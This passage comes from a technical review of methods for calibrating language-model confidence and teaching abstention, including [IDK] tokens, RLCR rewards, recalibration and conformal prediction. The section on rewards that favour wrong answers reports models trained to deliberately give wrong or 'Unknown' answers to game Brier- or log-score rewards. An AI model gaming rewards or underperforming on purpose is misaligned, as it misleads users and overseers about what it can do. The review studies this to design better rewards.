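| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every score when errors carry no penalty and raises every score when each error loses a point. This holds whether or not the prompt states the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty also helps the models make better decisions without the check. GPT-5's score without it rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

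### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that more knowledge and web search will not eliminate the problem, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as one about a birthday that nobody has published. They are right, but if such questions become rare, guessing on them will also matter less.

A more serious doubt is whether benchmarks cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores. This is plausible, but their experiment compares scoring rules on finished models and doesn't test how the rules affect development. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers is a more direct cause, and researchers can test it by changing the reward.

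Benchmarks could report calibration error, as *Humanity's Last Exam* does, instead of using penalties. But a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though a user who ignores the confidence figure gets a false answer every time.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Their three outcomes (right, wrong and abstain) also leave out useful hedges such as "I would guess Canberra". The hardest limit to overcome is that the rule depends on $q$, which the model has to estimate, and a stated penalty doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

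### A special token for ignorance

A fourth outcome in the softmax is useful only if training sometimes makes it the right one. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, create such training data from ordinary text. They add a token, [IDK], to the vocabulary and continue training a base model with an altered loss. When the model's top token differs from the one that actually comes next, part of the target moves to [IDK]:

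$$L = -(1-\lambda)\ln p_{\text{next}} - \lambda \ln p_{\text{IDK}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{next}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

Suppose the next token in the text is "Canberra", but the model gives it a probability of 0.20 and gives "Sydney" 0.50. Then $\lambda$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.20/0.50), or 0.30. If we treat $\lambda$ as fixed, each training step changes a token's logit in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability.

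| Token | Probability | Ordinary target | New target | New target minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Other tokens | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| [IDK] | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.29 |

The model still learns that "Canberra" is right, though more slowly than with the ordinary loss, where the figure would be +0.80. It also learns to give [IDK] more probability in similar contexts. When the top token is right, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra term, $-\ln(1-p_{\text{IDK}})$, penalises any probability on [IDK]. Without these safeguards, the model learned to predict [IDK] almost everywhere.

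Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens of text, with no labelled questions. Precision is the percentage of the model's attempted answers that are correct, and recall is the percentage of all questions that it answers correctly. The original model always answers, so both equal its accuracy.

| Questions | Original accuracy | Precision with [IDK] | Recall with [IDK] |
|---|---|---|---|
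| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 88.5 | 65.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, precision rose by 20 points without any loss of recall. But on PopQA, the model attempted only about 26% of the questions and lost 15 points of recall, over two-fifths of its right answers. Another method sampled several answers and abstained unless more than half agreed in meaning. It had similar recall on all five datasets and somewhat lower precision. The main advantage of [IDK] is that it needs only one answer at run time.

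The loss doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks a fact and a text that could reasonably continue in several ways. Suppose the model's top choice after "For breakfast I had" is "toast", with probability 0.30, and the text continues with "porridge", to which the model gave probability 0.03. Then $\lambda$ is 0.45, although the model has made no factual mistake. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names. The probability of [IDK] also can't be read as the chance of an error, because its target never exceeds one half.

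Training failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. They initially gave [IDK] so little probability that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous.

### Examples built from the model's own errors

Developers can also start from questions with known answers. In R-Tuning, a method from 2023, the model first answers a set of training questions. Developers then add "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, and fine-tune the model on these examples.

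A single attempt gives a noisy label, though. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, chance decides whether the example is labeled "sure" or "unsure". Kadavath and colleagues reduced this noise by sampling 30 answers per question when they trained P(IK). *TIAR* (2026) describes another variant, which uses preference training to teach a model to pick "I don't know" from a prepared set of answers.

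All these labels describe the model as it was before training. Reinforcement learning instead scores new answers as the model changes, which may help the model learn a more general way of judging its answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the confidence. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

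$$q - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $q$, which earns $q^2$ on average. Since $q^2$ increases with $q$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40.

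The RLCR reward can be derived from the threshold rule. Stating 70% confidence is like agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and to abstain at every threshold above it. Multiplying the scores in the threshold rule by $1-t$ makes a right answer earn $1-t$ and a wrong one lose $t$. Integrating these scores over thresholds from 0 to $c$ gives $c - c^2/2$ for a right answer and $-c^2/2$ for a wrong one. Doubling them gives the two RLCR rewards, $2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one.

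Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They made certain HotpotQA questions harder by removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on and on five or six other question sets. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) using 10 bins.

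| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

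On the training task, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the improvement carried over to other questions, where rewarding only right answers made calibration worse than in the base model. But the calibration error on those questions, 0.21 or 0.25, is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%.

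The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for right answers lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Rewarding a model only with the negative Brier score favours answering wrongly on purpose. A model that reports an honest 70% confidence gets −0.21 on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

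Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA that had some sources removed. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
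| Right answers and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Right answers and doubled Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Right answers and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled Brier score, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is $q - 2q(1-q)$. This is negative when $q$ is below 0.5, so the model gains by giving up on harder questions. With the log score, the break-even value of $q$ is about 0.65. In both cases, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, as predicted. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

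Tan and colleagues characterise the rewards that avoid this incentive and show that some penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, while others do the reverse. Models trained with the first kind generally stated lower confidence than models trained with the second, so a developer can choose whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on which is safer.

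Training with a sound reward can still fail. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that under an RLCR-style reward, the stated confidence of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned the training settings only a little. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard confidence training improved ECE and the Brier score but lowered AUROC, meaning the models became worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

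One likely obstacle is that models use only a few confidence values. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with RLCR and three similar methods stayed overconfident on a set of mathematics problems and mostly stated a few round numbers. If a model always writes 0.9, reinforcement learning gives it no reward signal for 0.6.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

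A model can also learn to follow the threshold directly, without stating a confidence. The user writes the required confidence in the prompt, and the model either answers or abstains. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this by training with randomly chosen thresholds and matching penalties, but the model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold.

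*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and two abstain. The rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0 at a threshold of 0.5, and −9, −9, 0 and 0 at a threshold of 0.9. After the division, both groups become −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

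Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. To stop the huge penalties near a threshold of 1 from dominating training, it gradually shrinks all the rewards at high thresholds. Because all three rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, this doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the threshold again made almost no difference.

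The method is an advance, but 81% is below the 90% requested. The next table shows where a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short. The shortfall at each threshold is how far accuracy on answered questions was below it, or zero if the model met it. The table gives the average over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For RLCR, a program kept only answers whose stated confidence reached the threshold. The training questions came from HotpotQA and mathematics.

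| Questions | RLEC accuracy without abstaining | Shortfall, right answers only | Shortfall, RLCR | Shortfall, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27.3% | 0.221 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Mixed exam (MMLU-Pro) | 76.7% | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 47.1% | 0.108 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.209 |
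| SimpleQA-Verified | 8.3% | 0.372 | 0.367 | 0.368 |

The model largely failed to follow the threshold on the tests of obscure facts in the bottom two rows. A shortfall of 0.368 on SimpleQA-Verified implies that only about 9% of its attempted answers were right, barely more than when it answered every question. It abstained more than the model trained only for right answers, but its abstentions hardly separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Its combined scores were −0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified and −0.015 on AA-Omniscience, both below the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining.

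The contrast with AIME suggests that the kind of question matters. He et al. point out that a model can solve some competition problems and not others, while errors on SimpleQA more often reflect missing knowledge. A failed calculation may also be more likely than a false memory to leave signs in the written reasoning.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what confidence training teaches. They gave each of ten small open models an adapter and a probe, and trained it to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

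Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy averaged 0.73. This could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also arise if the probe measured answer consistency, which is how concentrated the probability is on one option, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues define consistency as one minus the entropy over the options, divided by its maximum. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" 97% and the other three cities 1% each, its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

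The two explanations fit different questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the table gives the correlation of the trained confidence with each quantity:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model gave the right option almost no probability on many of the medical questions, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. It was highly confident in answers that were consistently wrong.

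The arithmetic test was much closer to its training questions than the medical test was to its own, so Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the question sets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, confidence also followed accuracy more closely when the training data contained similar questions. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. It began to follow accuracy later, and this did not carry over.

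They conclude that a model can learn from examples which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar questions it can rely only on its own beliefs, and a firmly held false belief may look the same as a true one. This fits the self-consistent errors described earlier, which most other confidence scores also miss.

The two signals differ modestly on most sets because accuracy and consistency usually rise together. On science and medicine, the correlation with consistency was higher by 0.12 on average. The models were all small and answered without reasoning, so larger models that can check their answers may learn more.

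### Abstention in current frontier models

*AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, found that language models struggled to abstain appropriately. Damani and colleagues report that further training for reasoning often made them worse at this, as one would expect when rewards count only right answers.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), scores models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This is the threshold rule with $t = 0.5$. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score because it gave fewer wrong answers, although Grok 4 had the highest accuracy.

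Claude Fable 5.2 now leads both rankings at its highest effort setting, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it gave no full answer to the remaining 9%. Its index would have been 58 if it had answered those wrongly too, so abstaining added about 9 points, and most of its lead over the 2025 models came from higher accuracy. It still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

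The comparison over time is approximate, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that became too easy and corrected others. A different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate. A model can lower that rate by declining more often, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

Abstention has also begun to count in general rankings, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. In the October 2026 version of its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding false answers. A separate index of its own includes multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* with an option to decline.

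## Recalibrating the score and choosing when to abstain

Someone who can't retrain a model can still correct its confidence scores using questions with known answers, then set a score below which the system abstains. Simple corrections work well on questions that resemble those used for the correction and less reliably on others. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee about the average error rate over similar questions, but it doesn't give the probability that any one answer is correct.

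### Three corrections

Fitting a correction requires running the model on questions of the kind it will face and marking each answer right or wrong. Some of the answers are used to fit the correction, and the rest are used to test it.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a fitted number $T$. For a single confidence $c$, such as P(True), this means dividing the log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, by $T$. Platt scaling also fits a shift:

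$$c' = \sigma(as + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s$ is the original score, the log-odds. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and on 30% of those it gives with 50% confidence. A temperature of 2.59 turns the 90% into 70%, but no temperature changes the 50%, because its log-odds are zero. Platt scaling with $a = 0.77$ and $b = -0.85$ corrects both.

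Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the results. Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first and third are wrong. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method merges the second and third answers because the third has higher confidence but is wrong, while the second is right. It also gives the last two answers a confidence of 100% based on only two successes, which shows why it needs more data.

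Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how much labelled data different recalibration methods need. They studied Laya, a small model that gives a probability to each option in a list, and fitted a separate correction for each type of question. The last column shows roughly how many labelled answers per type each method needed to reach a similarly low error.

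| Method | What it fits | What it assumes | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One number | All log-odds are off by the same factor | 10 |
| Platt | Two numbers | An S-shaped curve fits the errors | 20 |
| Isotonic | A step function | Higher scores mean higher accuracy | 80 |

With 320 answers per type, Platt scaling had the lowest error. The questions were synthetic and a language model supplied the labels, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that isotonic regression on mathematics problems often worked with as few as 50 examples, depending on how hard the problems were. For every model and dataset they tried, averaging token probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning gave a lower ECE than using only the final answer's tokens.

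The more flexible methods often perform alike. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) points out that temperature and Platt scaling work only if higher confidence already tends to mean higher accuracy.

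### One temperature for semantic confidence

Changing the temperature can also change the answers that a model samples, and therefore its semantic confidence. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting one temperature for all tokens with two more flexible methods. One uses a small extra network to choose a temperature for each position in the text. The other is a version of Platt scaling with a separate scale and shift for every token in the vocabulary.

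The table gives the calibration error of semantic confidence for three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with ten answers sampled per question. The error is calculated using bins with equal numbers of answers. Natural Questions tests the model's memory, while SQuAD provides a passage containing the answer.

| Questions and model | $T=1$ | One fitted temperature | Temperature per position | Scale and shift per token |
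|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.356 | 0.057 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.487 | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.090 |

On Natural Questions, the single temperature clearly outperformed the alternatives. On SQuAD, where the models were about 95% accurate and already well calibrated, it worsened calibration slightly for two models and clearly for Mistral. It still improved the ranking there, raising Qwen's AUROC from 0.534 to 0.726. Correcting a finished score can't improve the ranking, but changing the temperature produces new samples, which can include alternatives that the old ones missed.

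Lamb and colleagues give two reasons why the flexible methods did worse. The first is that most tokens in an answer are filler, such as punctuation and common words, so a method with millions of parameters can lower its training loss by fitting filler instead of the tokens that carry the meaning. The position-by-position method often reached a training loss near zero and still gave worse semantic confidence. This shows that it overfit, but not that filler tokens were the cause. The second reason is that a separate shift for every token can change which token is most likely, whereas a single temperature keeps the tokens in the same order.

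For Llama on Natural Questions, the error was also lower at a temperature of 0.5 (0.158) than at 1, although the fitted temperature was 2. This is puzzling because lowering the temperature normally makes samples agree more, which should have increased an overconfident model's error. The size of the improvement over $T=1$ is therefore less certain than the advantage over the other fitted methods.

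The best temperature for Qwen was 1.80 on trivia and 2.41 on Natural Questions, so the temperature needs refitting for each kind of question. Sharing one temperature across kinds can make calibration worse. Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options, with an average confidence of 0.947 and an accuracy of 72%, but slightly underconfident on questions with three to five options. Using a single temperature for all questions raised its overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

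### Conformal prediction with 100 questions

Recalibration improves a score without promising anything about the result. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a 10% error target and 100 multiple-choice questions with known answers, it works like this:

1. Set aside 100 questions that resemble the future ones and played no part in fitting the score.
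2. For each question, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high value means that the right answer looked unlikely.
3. Sort the 100 values and take the 91st smallest. The general rule for $n$ questions and error target $\alpha$ is to take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, which here is 90.9 rounded up. Suppose this value is 0.85.
4. For a new question, return every option whose value is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

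If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the value for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls within the first 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th value instead would give 89.1%, just short of the target. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities aren't calibrated, but a bad model produces larger sets.

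| Model's probabilities | Answer set |
|---|---|
| Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.12, Melbourne 0.08 | Canberra |
| Canberra 0.45, Sydney 0.35, Melbourne 0.20 | All three |
| Ten cities with 0.10 each | Empty |

### What the 90% means

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, averaged over the choice of both the calibration questions and the new question. This does not mean that "Canberra" in the first row has a 90% chance of being right. Coverage can also vary by topic. If 80% of questions are about geography and 20% about history, coverage could be 95% on geography and 70% on history and still average 90%.

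The true coverage also depends on which 100 questions are in the calibration set. For a continuous score, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so one set might give 87% and another 93%. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Both results require exchangeability, meaning that the new question could swap places with any calibration question without changing the statistics. If users start asking about new topics, the guarantee no longer applies. It also covers correctness only as the labels define it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that looser criteria, such as accepting any answer close enough in meaning, can count incomplete or misleading responses as correct.

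### Empty and very large sets

A system can treat a very large set as "I don't know", since it rules out little. An empty set looks like "none of these", but in the table it occurs because the ten cities share the probability equally, which is just as likely to reflect ignorance. With three options whose probabilities sum to one, the set could never be empty at the 0.15 threshold, because at least one option must have a probability of 0.33 or more. Softmax discards the information needed to tell that none of the options fits. Scoring each option separately, for example with P(True), avoids the problem because the scores don't have to sum to one. If Sydney, Melbourne and Perth get 0.10, 0.08 and 0.03, all three fall below the threshold and the set is empty.

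Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover how often an empty set is right, because every calibration question had a right answer among its options. To extend it to questions with no right option, the calibration data must include some of them, labeled "none of these."

For free text, a program can't check every possible string. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) sample answers, group them by meaning and add an outcome, "Everything Else", for every answer the model didn't produce. They score a sampled answer as 1 minus its estimated probability and "Everything Else" as 2 minus the estimated probability of unseen answers. They estimate the probability of unseen answers with Turing's method, as the share of samples that occurred only once.

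In the earlier example with nine samples of "Canberra" and one of "Sydney", that share is 0.1, so "Everything Else" scores 1.9. For the battle that the model dated to six different years, three of which came up only once, it scores 1.7. If calibration on labelled questions gives a threshold of 1.8, only the set for the battle includes "Everything Else", which explicitly marks that the right answer may be none of those listed.

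A system could meet the guarantee by always including "Everything Else", so the useful measure is how often it includes that outcome. On grade-school mathematics with a 95% target, Noorani and colleagues' method included it in 16% of sets, while two earlier methods included it in 61% and 70% with the same average number of samples. The comparison used only 300 questions, and the researchers had to add the outcome to the earlier methods, which weren't designed for it.

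### Abstaining and removing claims

Most chatbots give one answer, so a rule for when to answer or abstain is often more useful than a set of possible answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 calibration questions right. Conformal abstention sets the minimum confidence for answering as low as possible while allowing at most nine wrong answers. It then counts the unseen question as one more error, which gives an error rate of (9 + 1)/101, or 9.9%, over all questions, including those where the model abstains.

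This limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. If the system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets nine wrong, that share is 9%, but 15% of the answers users see are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* notes that earlier work bounded the first rate. It aims to guarantee a bound on the second, which is what most users would expect "10% error" to mean.

No threshold can meet the second target without abstaining on some questions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof that a model with error rate $\mu$ must abstain on at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of questions for the guarantee to hold for any distribution. With an error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, the minimum is 22%. Reaching it requires a score that ranks every wrong answer below every right one.

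Simply choosing the threshold that gives 10% errors on labelled questions does not give that guarantee. Phillips and colleagues tuned their thresholds this way on held-out data and did not claim conformal validity. Their thresholds missed a strict target on biomedical questions.

For long answers, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that removes doubtful claims and keeps the rest. With 100 labelled answers, the method takes the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each answer and uses the 91st smallest of these scores as a threshold. Keeping only claims that score above the threshold leaves an answer with no false claims at least 90% of the time. The system can also replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, such as "in 1998" instead of "on 1 October 1998". An answer with every claim removed counts as a success because it contains nothing false,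 so it is important to check how much remains, as with "Everything Else".

### Checks before relying on the rule

A small test set produces an apparent calibration error even when the score is perfectly calibrated. Khan and Misri simulated such a score and found that chance could produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05 with 681 answers and 0.20 with 25. In a reliability diagram, this noise scatters points on both sides of the diagonal, mostly in bins with few answers. Real overconfidence puts most of the bins with many answers below the diagonal.

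Repeating the calculation with different bins is also worthwhile, because a bump in the diagram that disappears when the bin edges move is an artefact. On trivia and Natural Questions, Lamb and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of five methods for Qwen from equal-count bins and from a measure without bins. On SQuAD, where the methods' errors were similar, they moved by an average of 1.4 places between the two rankings.

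ECE needs a confidence between 0 and 1, which excludes scores such as semantic entropy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose rank calibration, which requires only that greater uncertainty go with lower average quality. If five equal groups of answers, ordered from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the third and fourth are in the wrong order. Each is one place (0.2 of the range) from where it should be, so the average error across the five groups is 0.08. In a bar chart of accuracy by uncertainty, the fourth bar would be taller than the third. Isotonic regression would merge those two groups and assign them their average accuracy, 0.55.

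Rank calibration also works with graded quality scores, so it needs no cut-off for what counts as right. The choice of cut-off can change which method looks best. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, an answer's probability looked worse than the other scores when a slight overlap with the reference answer counted as right, but best when the cut-off was strict. However, a score can be perfectly rank-calibrated and still almost useless for choosing which answers to check, for example if accuracy only falls from 0.62 to 0.61 to 0.60 as uncertainty rises.

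A plot of accuracy against the share of questions answered shows whether a threshold is worth having. For the 100 answers in the first section's calibration table, it gives:

| Lowest confidence bin answered | Share answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 70% | 69% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 90% | 64% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100% | 62% |

No threshold between these bins brings the error rate near 10%, and recalibrating the score wouldn't change that. A flat curve means the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A dip at the left end, where the system answers only the questions it is most confident about, means some of its most confident answers are wrong.

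Each subgroup needs its own reliability diagram. Laya's overall diagram was close to the diagonal because overconfidence on one type of question cancelled underconfidence on another, and only separate diagrams showed the two curves on opposite sides of the diagonal. With a 10% error target and one threshold for all questions, the system answered 6.9% of them, and 13% of those answers were wrong. Recalibrating each type separately raised the share answered to 46.3%, with 10.5% of answers wrong. Keeping the original scores and setting a separate threshold for each type did nearly as well (45.4% answered, 10.3% wrong). Most of the benefit therefore came from separating the types, so someone who only needs to decide whether to answer or abstain may not need calibrated probabilities.

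The final test should use questions from a source that played no part in the fitting. Khan and Misri's correction helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when they split the questions at random, but only 21 when they held out a whole question set. Ma and colleagues found that a correction could transfer well from one dataset to another but poorly in the opposite direction. When a correction fails to transfer, the plotted curve for the original data stays on the diagonal, while the curve for the new data bends away from it, usually below. For a conformal method, the sign of failure is coverage below the target by more than chance explains.

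### How people read the figure

Even an accurate confidence figure may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice but did not make better decisions overall, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 American users of AI. Each person saw one chatbot response about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some responses were wrong, and most responses came with an indicator, such as a "high confidence" label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a list of sources.

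Warren and colleagues found that people rated the accuracy of responses marked as high confidence at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Once people learned whether the response was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the response was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Confident errors reduced trust slightly more than hesitant ones, and Warren and colleagues suggest that indicators should err on the side of caution.

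Their interviews with eight users help explain why a percentage has so little effect. Some took it as the chance that the response was right, others as the share of the response that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

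The experiment assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the response was right, and each person saw only one example. So it can't show whether people would learn to use a well-calibrated figure over time. The interviews do suggest spelling out what the figure means, for example "of 100 answers with this score, about 85 were right".
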